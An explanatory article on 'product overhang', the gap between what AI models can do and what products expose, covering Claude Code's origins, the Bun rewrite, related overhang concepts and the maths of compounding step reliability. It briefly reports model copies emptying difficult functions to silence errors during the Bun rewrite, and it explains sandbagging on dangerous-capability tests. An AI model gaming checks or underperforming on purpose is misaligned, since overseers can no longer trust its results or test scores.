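# Product overhang and unnoticed jumps in AI ability

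## What product overhang is

Product overhang is the gap between what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can already do and what products let it do. The earliest confirmed uses of the term, from February 2026, come from Boris Cherny, the engineer at the AI company Anthropic who created Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software on a programmer's computer. The gap matters commercially because a company can close it without training a better model, and for safety because an ability that no product exposes may have gone unchecked.

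### Models, harnesses and evals

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers train it by having a computer adjust billions of internal numbers until the output fits the examples and goals they have chosen. Because they don't write its abilities by hand, they have to try out the finished model, like everyone else, to discover some of what it can do. Companies revise their models often, and each version is called a build, which may be a dated snapshot, an internal candidate or a public release.

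Even a strong model cannot book a flight by itself. A company that sells a travel-booking assistant surrounds the model with software, called the harness, that passes on the customer's request, adds standing instructions (the system prompt), offers tools such as a flight search and a payment form, and stores the customer's preferences. When the model's output calls for a flight search, the harness runs the search and feeds the results back as text, and the cycle repeats until the trip is booked. Engineers call a system that works this way an agent. Customers always use the model and the harness together, and either can limit what the assistant can do. If the harness has no tool for cancelling a ticket, the assistant cannot rebook a stranded passenger, however capable the model is.

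To find out how well the assistant works, the company can write an eval, a test that gives an AI system a task and scores the result by a fixed rule. One task might be to book a return trip from Boston to Lisbon for under $900, landing before noon on 3 May. A grader decides whether each attempt at the task succeeded. The grader can be a person, another model or code. Here, a few lines of code that compare the booking record with the dates, landing time and price would be enough. Output varies between attempts, so the company runs the task many times and reports the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Fourteen successes in 20 attempts is a pass rate of 70%. An eval suite is a collection of tasks that the company keeps and runs together.

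A pass rate applies only to the build and harness tested. Suppose the company tests its newest build with a cancellation tool, and it rebooks stranded passengers correctly in 18 out of 20 attempts, while the assistant on sale still has no such tool. Product overhang is what customers lose when the model could perform a service that the product does not offer.

### Cherny's definition

Cherny explained the idea to the journalist Casey Newton in a 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He said an overhang exists when the model is "totally capable" of some task and yet "no one has built the product that lets the model do it". By this definition, the model must already have the ability and lack only a product, so better software closes the gap without further training. The term is therefore narrower than the older phrase "capability overhang",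 which covers unused ability of any kind.

Cherny uses the word "hobbling" for what a product does when it holds its model back. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* quotes him as saying that often "the product gets in the way". A travel assistant with no cancellation tool leaves an ability unused, while one whose instructions forbid rebooking hobbles a model that could do it. Customers lose the service either way, and the definition at the head of this section covers both cases.

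### How Claude Code began

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 to work in a very small group called Labs. Coding products at the time were code editors or add-ons to them, and they mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. Labs had a vague sense that the models could support something more. Cherny told the Y Combinator podcast Lightcone (2026) that nobody was confident enough in any one idea to say what it should be, and that nobody had asked him for the tool he ended up making. "There was no master plan", he said in an earlier interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*.

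Cherny had never used Anthropic's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model, and he wanted to learn it. He wrote a small chat program that ran in the terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands, because that spared him from designing an interface. He then gave the model one tool, taken from an example in Anthropic's documentation, that let it run commands on his machine. When he asked it to read a file, the model used the standard command that prints one. He then asked what music he was listening to, and the model looked up the answer in his music player by writing a short script in AppleScript, a language he did not know. "I didn't think the model could do that", he said on Lightcone.

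The model had not changed between Cherny's first chat program and the music question, but one borrowed tool had been added to the harness. Cherny was using the public API, so any outside developer could have made the same discovery that autumn.

Cherny's colleagues took to the prototype faster than he expected, though not at once. When he posted a demonstration on the company's internal chat, it got two reactions. About two days after finishing the first prototype, he gave it to his team, and the next day the engineer who sat across from him was writing code with it. *How Claude Code is built*, a September 2025 article by Orosz based on interviews with the team, dates a version fit for wider use inside the company to November 2024. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Cherny was not forcing engineers to use the tool, but the chart of daily users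 rose so steeply that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked at a launch review whether he was.

The accounts differ in some details. Newton gives the same percentages in Platformer, but in that interview Cherny describes a slower spread, first to the people sitting around him, then to the next ring of colleagues and, "a few weeks in", to much of the company. Both can be true if the percentages start from the November release and Cherny's story starts from the prototype. Cherny names the model as Sonnet 3.5 and Orosz calls it Claude 3.6, a common nickname for the build of Sonnet 3.5 that Anthropic released in October 2024.

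A more important disagreement is about how much the model could do. According to The AI Corner, Claude models were already writing entire files and functions while products offered only single-line completion. But Cherny told Platformer that the best the model could manage then was "fancy autocomplete", and he told Lightcone that it "was not very good at coding yet". He used his prototype mainly to run git, the program that tracks changes to code, and other routine commands. Colleagues tried it on unit tests, small checks on pieces of a program, where mistakes did little harm. Even when Claude Code was released to the public in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of his code.

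Cherny's version deserves more weight than The AI Corner's because he was there. It suggests that the overhang in 2024 was smaller than in the popular story. The model had an unused ability to operate a computer through typed commands, but it could not yet do a software engineer's work, so Claude Code was a bet that a later model would. "We build for the model 6 months from now", Cherny said of Anthropic's approach. A product built that way needs abilities its model doesn't have yet, which is the reverse of overhang, but it is ready when a better model arrives. By Cherny's account, early versions of Claude Code ran for about 30 seconds before going astray, and by the time of the Platformer interview he had hundreds of agents working overnight for five to 20 hours at a time. Orosz reports that by September 2025 the tool was generating revenue of more than $500 million a year.

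### When the term appeared

Cherny told Platformer that in 2024 "we had this feeling that there was a product overhang". He was recalling a feeling, so the quote does not show that anyone used the term then. His earliest dated use of it is in a Hacker News comment of 11 February 2026, in a thread called *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*. Users were angry that the tool now showed only how many files it had read, instead of naming them. Cherny replied that products built on a language model keep changing because the model does. He described a constant feeling that "the model is outpacing what any given product is able to offer", and called it product overhang. In the Lightcone interview that month, he spoke of an "insane feeling of product overhang" that had not gone away since 2024.

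*Product Overhang* (2026), a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, ties the term to a talk Cherny gave at Y Combinator alongside the launch of the model Claude Opus 5. Envisioning added the entry on 31 July 2026, more than five months after the Hacker News comment, so the talk may have spread the term but cannot be its origin. Orosz's September 2025 account of how Claude Code began does not use the phrase. The earliest confirmed use is from February 2026, though Cherny may well have used the phrase among colleagues before that.

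His usage shifted slightly between the two. On Hacker News, overhang is an ongoing condition in which every product lags behind its model. In the Platformer interview, it is a particular product that nobody has made. The second sense is easier to test, because it involves a specific ability, and one can check whether any product on the market makes that ability available.

### Three forms of the gap

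Envisioning lists three ways in which a product can fall behind its model, and the list is useful even where the details need correcting.

The simplest kind of product overhang is an interface that exposes too little of what the model can do. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 models could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for several long books. The essay *Smarter AI, Stagnant UX* reports that Gemini's web and client apps froze when a user pasted in a few thousand tokens, under 1% of what the model could accept. This is one user's report of a fault that Google could fix, but it shows how an app can block input that the model could handle.

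Sometimes a product hides a model's ability by withholding information the model needs. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes going back to a software bug with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Given all the code repositories needed to understand the problem, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began working to let its code reviews use additional repositories. A review tool without them would have hidden Opus 4.7's ability but made no difference to Opus 4.6 in that case, so the same interface can be adequate for one model and restrict the next.

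Instructions written for a weaker model also cause the gap. Suppose an early build of the travel assistant often misjudged connection times, so the engineers told it to offer only direct flights. A later build handles connections well, but the instruction is still there, and customers never see the cheaper trip. The examples Anthropic used to put in Claude Code's system prompt had a similar effect. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic explained the cut by saying that examples "tend to constrain" the newest models, whose own ideas are more varied than the examples.

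An old instruction creates overhang only if it makes the result worse, which you can test by removing it and comparing. Envisioning is too loose here, because it counts any instruction that tells a model to do what it would do anyway. Such an instruction wastes space, but the customer loses nothing by it. Cherny similarly advises users whose instruction files for Claude Code have grown to thousands of tokens to delete the file, see where the model goes wrong and put instructions back a few at a time. He expects them to need fewer with each new model. In his experience, extra software around a model improves performance by perhaps 10% or 20%, and the next model then wipes out the gain.

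Product overhang can also occur when nobody tries a task because older models failed at it. If the travel company's staff remember an assistant that botched every trip with more than two stops, they will not build a page for planning a six-city tour, and no customer will ask for one. This form is the hardest to document because there are no failed attempts to record. The best-known possible example is a piece of software engineering from May 2026.

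### The rewrite of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 in the programming language Zig, and Claude Code runs on it. Zig leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because its code freed memory twice, too early or never. The language Rust catches many of these mistakes before a program can run, but Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate it, with no new features or fixes in the meantime. So he had settled on stricter coding rules instead.

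Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, which gave Sumner access to a pre-release build of the model Claude Fable 5. He set aside a week to see whether it could do the translation. "At first, I didn't expect it to work," he writes.

He spent about three hours working out with the model how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had it write the answers as a guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version, two more looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once.

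At first, copies overwrote each other's work within minutes, and later some made error messages disappear by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, Sumner changed the procedure and left the coding to the models. After the whole translation was done, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors, and the models worked through those too.

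Bun's existing tests could check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the Zig one, because Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. On one operating system, there are more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six target platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running before he accepted the new code. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers who already knew the code a year.

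The tests missed some faults that the rewrite introduced. Sumner lists 19, all since repaired, and most were in places where a line looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He works for Anthropic and has an interest in making the rewrite sound successful, but others can inspect the result. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

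The rewrite is an imperfect example of an untried task. Sumner bases his stated doubts on experience with rewrites by people, which he calls historically "a terrible idea", and not on failures by older models. The build was also new and not yet public, so the ability had not gone unused for long. His earlier decision does fit, because he had ruled out the better solution based on an outdated estimate of the work involved, and a trial lasting days overturned that estimate.

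Envisioning instead credits the rewrite to Opus 5 and "one prompt plus steering". Sumner says the model was Fable, as does Orosz in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The claim about a single prompt is more misleading, because Sumner ran about 50 separate automated workflows and spent most of the 11 days watching their output and correcting the procedure. He says he would have had to write his own harness without Claude Code's feature for coordinating many copies of a model. Nobody knows how far the same build would have got from one prompt.

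## How product overhang differs from other gaps between ability and use

Writers on AI have several names for unused ability, and they often use one name for gaps that need different fixes. A company can close product overhang by writing better software, but most similar gaps need something else, such as staff training, cheaper computing or a change to the model itself.

### Capability overhang

Capability overhang is the broadest of these terms because it covers ability that goes unused for any reason. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, days after the model's release. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface" (reposted in Willison, 2023). He expected people to discover that extent together over the coming years, and said nobody could know the full extent of plausible misuses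 until then. Clark was describing a gap in knowledge, which people close by trying things out.

Since then the term has come to be more about use. OpenAI alone gave it three meanings in January 2026. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later George Osborne (2026), the former British chancellor who heads the company's programme for governments, described it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. The report he was introducing, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), compares what AI tools can do with what a typical user does with them. Osborne's version hardly concerns ability, because his gap would disappear if everyone used AI equally badly, while the other two would not shrink.

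OpenAI estimated the size of the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. This is weak evidence of unused ability, because easy questions need little reasoning and part of the difference comes from heavy users sending more messages. Per message, the ratio was just under three. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the limit of what the tools can do. More directly, the same report found that 19% of active users on paid business accounts had never tried the data analysis feature. Product overhang does not explain this, because those users already had the product.

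Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers the phrase "model overhang". Chopra (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026*, quotes him as saying that "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it". The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treats his remarks and OpenAI's as one story, in which the users are the bottleneck and the models are fine, an account that suits companies that sell AI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks a product people clearly want, since 80% of its users use it a couple of times a week at most. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere.

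Ethan Mollick (2026), a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI, defines capability overhang in *The Overhang* as the gap between what models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them". He encountered this gap when he gave GPT-6 Astra a copy of his forthcoming book and asked for a trailer. In 45 minutes, without clear instructions, the model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, and added voices, music and sound effects. Mollick had not known that the model could operate Blender, but his tools already allowed it to, so this was capability overhang without product overhang. If he had only had access to a chat window that returned text, there would have been product overhang as well.

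### The elicitation gap

An elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it would get if testers used prompting, tools, computing time or further training to draw out everything it can do. The gap is a measurement error, and testers close it through better elicitation. It matters most to people who use test scores to judge whether a model is dangerous, because a low score may only mean that the model was poorly tested.

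Takeshi Kojima and colleagues published the classic example in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They gave arithmetic word problems to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When they asked for the answer directly, it solved 17.7% of a set called MultiArith. When they started its reply with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote out its working, a second prompt drew the final answer from that working, and the score rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school problems, the same phrase raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%. "Zero-shot" means that the prompts contained no worked examples. A team at Google had shown a few months earlier that adding them also helped.

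How long the ability had gone unnoticed depends on the version of the model. The version that produced those scores was only months old. But the phrase also raised the MultiArith score of the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, from about 3% to about 20%. A weaker form of the ability had therefore been available for nearly two years to anyone who typed those five words.

Whether it was also product overhang depends on the product. A programmer with direct access to GPT-3 could have typed the phrase at any time. But children using a homework app that sent their questions to the model without the phrase would have missed most of its arithmetic ability, with no way of knowing. Developers later trained models to reason before answering without being asked, as OpenAI's o1 did when it was released in September 2024.

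### Gaps that better software would not close

Compute overhang exists when the world has more computing power than current AI methods put to use. If somebody finds a better method, AI can improve suddenly, because the machines to run it are already there. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this with the early web, which spread fast because homes and offices already had computers and modems. A reader commenting on the blog of the research group AI Impacts suggested that a pause in frontier AI development might create such an overhang, since computing would keep getting cheaper. Developers close the gap by using the spare machines, but in 2026 they had few, and the large cloud companies were saying that demand exceeded their supply.

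Slow adoption is the gap that remains when a product works but firms have not yet organised themselves to benefit from it. In Mollick (2026), *The Organizational AI Gap*, executives at many large companies describe a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole has not. Mollick thinks this is largely because AI labs build for one person working alone, so a firm with 10,000 users has 10,000 private accounts and no shared advantage. To the extent that he is right, a product for groups would help, and some of what looks like slow adoption is product overhang. But he also reports a Google study in which an AI teammate, placed on more than 20 real teams for five months, did a lot of useful work but also posted a link to a colleague's unfinished draft that the colleague had not wanted anyone to see. A model that misjudges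 what colleagues want shared lacks an ability, and firms would be right to hesitate to use it.

Cherny's favourite comparison, the tractor, also combines obstacles to adoption with the lack of a suitable product. He told Platformer that the tractor dates from the 1890s but did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Two obstacles to adoption were that farmers needed training and that horses were cheaper for a long time. He also mentions that early tractors might work for wheat but not for corn, so a corn farmer in 1910 still needed someone to build a tractor that suited the crop.

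A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Its instructions or training lead it to do this in certain situations, such as when the input looks like a test of dangerous skills. A tester may mistake the low score for an ordinary elicitation gap, but better prompts and tools may not raise it. Fixing the problem requires detecting the behaviour and then removing its cause, usually by changing the instructions or retraining the model.

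### Four hard cases

Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in ten tries. Whether this is product overhang depends on how easily software can recognise a success. The travel assistant from the previous section can compare a proposed itinerary with the customer's dates and budget before it pays for anything. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 90% in 22. A product that keeps trying and shows the customer only what passes the check would therefore turn a poor model into a decent service, which makes this a case of product overhang. In practice the figures will be lower, because some requests will fail on every attempt. Retrying gains nothing when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one without doing the whole job again, as with much legal or medical advice. In those cases, the model isn't good enough yet.

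Now suppose it succeeds every time but uses $600 of computing to arrange a $900 trip. The ability is real and unused, so it is capability overhang. But no company could sell the service, so it is not product overhang unless a better harness could do the same work for much less. The answer can also depend on the customer and the date. Sumner's rewrite of Bun would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, which is far too much for arranging a holiday but much less than paying three engineers for a year. Prices also change over time. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the payments company Ramp showing that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in September, though some of the drop came from firms switching to cheaper models.

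An ability that the maker withholds for safety is harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) calls a "defanged Mythos" because it blocked security work. This fits the definition of product overhang, since the model could do something that products did not let it do. Cherny's phrasing, that "no one has built the product", fits less well, because Anthropic knew what it was leaving out. It makes sense to count withheld abilities but list them separately, because an engineer who found one in a table of gaps and closed it would be undoing a safeguard.

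If the model needs further training before it succeeds, the gap is not product overhang, even when the training is short and cheap. Training changes the numbers inside the model and so produces a new build. Testers do count further training as elicitation, and those assessing danger have good reason to, because anyone who stole the model could train it too. But the term product overhang should apply only when the build stays fixed, because otherwise it would cover any ability the model might gain from later training.

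### A way to measure it

Those rulings suggest a simple measure of product overhang: the best pass rate a build can reach on a set of tasks under strong elicitation (prompts, tools and computing time, but no further training), minus the pass rate the same build reaches on those tasks inside the product. The same limit on cost per attempt applies to both rates.

The travel company might have 40 tasks, run each one 20 times in each condition, and allow $5 of computing per attempt. These numbers are invented:

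| Tasks | Best pass rate found | Pass rate in the product | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 simple return trips | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| 10 rebookings after a cancellation | 90% | 0% | 90 |
| 10 six-city tours | 58% | 20% | 38 |
| All 40 | 85% | 52% | 33 |

The rows for each type of task are more useful than the overall gap of 33 points. Rebooking is a quarter of the suite but contributes 22.5 of the 33 points, all because the model has no cancellation tool. Six-city tours would improve too, but the model fails on 42% of them even at its best, and no known product work on this build would fix that. Improving simple trips is hardly worth an afternoon of engineering work.

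The best pass rate found may be well below the best one possible, so the measure tends to understate the gap. A tester who measured GPT-3's arithmetic in 2021, for example, would have put the ceiling far too low because the prompt lacked one phrase. Luck can make the measure overstate the gap, because a team that tries thirty set-ups and keeps the highest score will have picked a lucky run as well as a good set-up. Running the winning set-up again on fresh tasks removes most of this error. Sometimes the product itself is the best set-up anyone has tried, in which case its own score is the ceiling and the measured gap is zero.

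A more serious problem is that the table leaves out tasks nobody thought to try, which are where overhang is hardest to see. It will also show no gap for a model that deliberately underperforms in both conditions. The size of a gap doesn't measure how much anyone wants the missing service, either. Closing a ninety-point gap on rebooking may be worth a lot to an airline and almost nothing to a company whose customers never cancel.

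Synopticon Research (2026), an unsigned website, gives a rough idea of how large real gaps might be. It collected 64 cases in which testers had run the same model on the same benchmark in two different harnesses. The median difference was 15.6 points, and in a tenth of the cases it was 37 or more. These cases compare two harnesses, not a product with the best known set-up, and they come from whatever public leaderboards happened to list. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench, also had scoring errors. Still, the figures make it plausible that a poor harness can lower a model's score substantially.

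### What holds ability back

Cherny attributes the gap to missing products. "The model can do all these things, and there's no product that lets it", he told Platformer in 2026. Mollick largely agrees. In *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he observes that only programming has really complete specialised interfaces, because programmers staff the labs and build for themselves. Most other people use a chat window. He cites an experiment in which financial professionals used GPT-4o to do a valuation. They became more productive, but the sprawling answers overwhelmed them and seemed to reduce the gain. Mollick expects each better interface to feel like a leap in AI ability, even when the model is the same.

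In one of Cherny's own stories, however, the improvement came from a new model in an existing product. He tries out every new model, and while testing one he asked Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to book his travel. Cowork had usually done "okay" at this. This time it worked for a couple of hours and booked eight flights and five hotels, with one mistake, a room at about $5,000 a night.

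#### The argument over December 2025

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns a few weeks at the end of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and by January many programmers were saying that coding agents had become good enough to rely on. In *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), published in Stratechery in March, the business analyst Ben Thompson writes that the release drew little attention and that Claude Code suddenly seemed far more capable "at some point in December". He concludes that changes to Claude Code's harness, the software around the model, made the difference. If he is right, the model had a large product overhang in its first weeks, which Anthropic then closed.

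Thompson does not name a specific change to the harness, and the delay has a simpler explanation. Willison, who had tried Claude Code before and found that he had to correct it too often, says Opus 4.5 was the first model whose default result was generally right. He and many others experimented with it over the December holidays, and by January they were ready to use the tools for work. On this account, the ability arrived in November and people noticed it when they had time off. Willison (2026) was already describing models that "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" on 4 January, so his view is not hindsight. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, takes a middle position and credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness.

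The research organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model fails half the time. In February a METR researcher compared Claude Code and OpenAI's rival tool Codex with METR's own default harnesses, one of which just has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. With Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither commercial tool did better than the default harnesses. That counts against Thompson's claim, since a harness that had transformed Opus 4.5 should have beaten a generic one.

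It does not settle the matter, because results differ between models and tests. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, the investor Tunguz reports tests by the security company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 produced working code 61.5% of the time in Codex and 87.2% in the rival editor Cursor. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference between Claude Code and Cursor was only 3.9 points. These figures come from a vendor and cover two models. A direct test would run Opus 4.5 and its predecessor in both the November and January versions of Claude Code, but neither Thompson nor Willison reports one. On present evidence, Willison's explanation is better supported.

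METR's result is less of a problem for Cherny than for Thompson, because missing products can hold back a great deal of ability even if refining existing products adds little. Even METR's simplest harness lets a model act and see the results, which is more than most products offered in 2024. Claude became able to look up the song Cherny was playing when it went from having no tools to having one. Going from a plain harness to a polished one may add little on many tasks, and Cherny puts the usual benefit of extra software at 10% or 20%.

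By September Thompson had his own doubts about a different part of his argument. He had reasoned that agents need a model and a harness made for each other, so Anthropic and OpenAI would keep most of the profit. In Thompson (2026), *Frontier Overhangs*, he says he has "wavered" on how much the model companies' harnesses matter. He had since built a harness himself, with difficulty. Microsoft had been his main example of a company forced to adopt Anthropic's whole product, but Nadella had told him that this was temporary and that Microsoft now ran several makers' models in its own harness. If outsiders can build good harnesses, anyone with access to the model could try to close the product overhang.

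The same essay discusses a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to "pace the frontier" for safety's sake. Thompson believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that slower model releases would also benefit the leading labs commercially, by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that rapid improvement has created. A pause would stop model ability from rising while product teams caught up, though it would not close any existing gap by itself.

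#### Unreliable models, or models that are too good

Other observers blame the models rather than the products. An operations lead at the data company Scale AI, interviewed by Jan-Erik Asplund for *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, found that agents become much less reliable once a task involves more than four or five connected systems. Cherny partly agrees. His remark that coding is "solved" applied to the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple programs, and he told Platformer that the model still makes mistakes on the huge codebases of customers such as NASA. In a demonstration, a model that books twelve of thirteen reservations correctly can look as if it can plan a trip, but the customer has to check all thirteen to find the $5,000 room. The failure is product overhang if the harness could have caught the error with a price limit. If no simple check would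 catch such errors, the model never fully had the ability.

The opposite view is that models can already do more than customers need. In the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*, published in November 2026, Chris Selland applies the business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. Under this theory, market leaders keep improving a product for their most demanding customers until it is too powerful and expensive for ordinary ones, who switch to something cheaper that is good enough. Selland built a model to forecast the football World Cup and found that the job did not need a frontier AI system.

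Buying patterns partly fit his argument. According to Ramp figures reported by Fortune, the share of business usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models, and Tunguz finds that 84% of its tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

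At that price difference, though, many buyers would choose the weaker model even if they had a use for the stronger one, so the figures reflect price as much as need. They also record only what people do with the products on offer. A travel company that has never seen an assistant rebook a stranded passenger will buy a cheap model to answer questions about baggage, and its purchases will make it look satisfied. Usage data cannot distinguish a customer who does not need an ability from one who has never had the chance to use it. To find out, someone has to build the product, or at least a rough prototype, and offer it to the customer. That is how Cherny learned that Anthropic's engineers wanted an agent in the terminal.

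## How ability can jump from one build to the next

A prototype shows what one build can do, but the next build may do much better in the same product, as Cherny found when a new model booked his travel. A jump is a rise in pass rate between two builds large enough to change what a product can offer. It doesn't require a dramatic advance in training, because a small gain on each step of a task can produce a large gain on the whole task.

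### Many steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of finishing the task is p^n. If planning a six-city tour takes 50 steps, a build that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of tours, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. The difference is large because a single mistake fails the tour, and the first build makes an average of 2.5 mistakes per tour while the second makes 0.5.

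The same four-point gain has no visible effect when p is lower. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.84 lifts the success rate from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 6,000, so a company that tried both builds would almost certainly see only failures.

The formula also gives the length of task that a model can finish half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 14 steps when p is 0.95, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a one-step test, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

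The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that one step's result does not affect another's, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The last assumption is the easiest to relax. If the model notices and fixes a share c of its mistakes in time, each step ends up right with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 0.95, a model that fixes half its mistakes finishes 28% of the 50-step tours, and one that fixes four in five finishes 61%, the same as if p had risen to 0.99 with no repairs. A new build's completion rate can therefore jump because the model checks its work better, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. Checking helps less when a mistake is irreversible, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day.

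### How the formula holds up on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested the other assumptions on a simple task in which a model could go wrong only in carrying out the steps. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tried were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when answering without working anything out first. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

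The model's accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, partly because it had to take in more and more text. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong, even though the researchers scored only the new addition and ignored any inherited error. Larger models handled a long, correct history better, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

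Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that don't reason first, deleting old turns from the history helped, and a harness can do that without a new build. With at least 80% success, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in one go and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could do 432, while large models that answered directly could do no more than six. Adding up numbers is far simpler than real work, so a high score is necessary for long tasks but does not guarantee success at them.

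The philosopher Toby Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted AI agents' results on METR's software tasks well. If that is right, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task succeeds 64% of the time on a two-hour one. In 2026, Ord instead concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

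*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose steps succeed 99% of the time in half of the 50-step tours and 91% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model finishes about 31% of the tours, nearly all of them from the easy half, instead of the 8% it would finish if every step had a 95% chance of success. The risk of failure seems to fall as the tours go on only because the hard tours fail early, leaving mostly easy ones.

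Zhao also found an effect in the opposite direction. In four experiments with two open models, he doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Average accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, and longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for much of the difference. The formula can therefore underestimate success because tasks vary, or overestimate it because steps get harder inside a longer task. It explains why small gains can become large ones, but a company has to run whole tasks to measure the size of those gains.

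### How reliable a product has to be

Success compounds over repeated attempts as it does over steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all k succeed. If a single attempt succeeds 75% of the time, three in a row succeed about 42% of the time. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose customers expect them to work every time.

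The table shows both measures for five independent attempts.

| Success on a single try | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | about 0% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 77% |

A new build that raises the success rate on a single attempt from 60% to 95% greatly improves a travel assistant that spends customers' money unsupervised, because five correct bookings in a row go from rare to likely. The same build barely helps a programming tool that makes five attempts and keeps one that passes its tests, because that tool already succeeded 99% of the time. A build that goes from 10% to 30% doubles the programming tool's success rate but leaves the travel assistant useless. Whether a new build contains a jump therefore depends on the product as well as the model.

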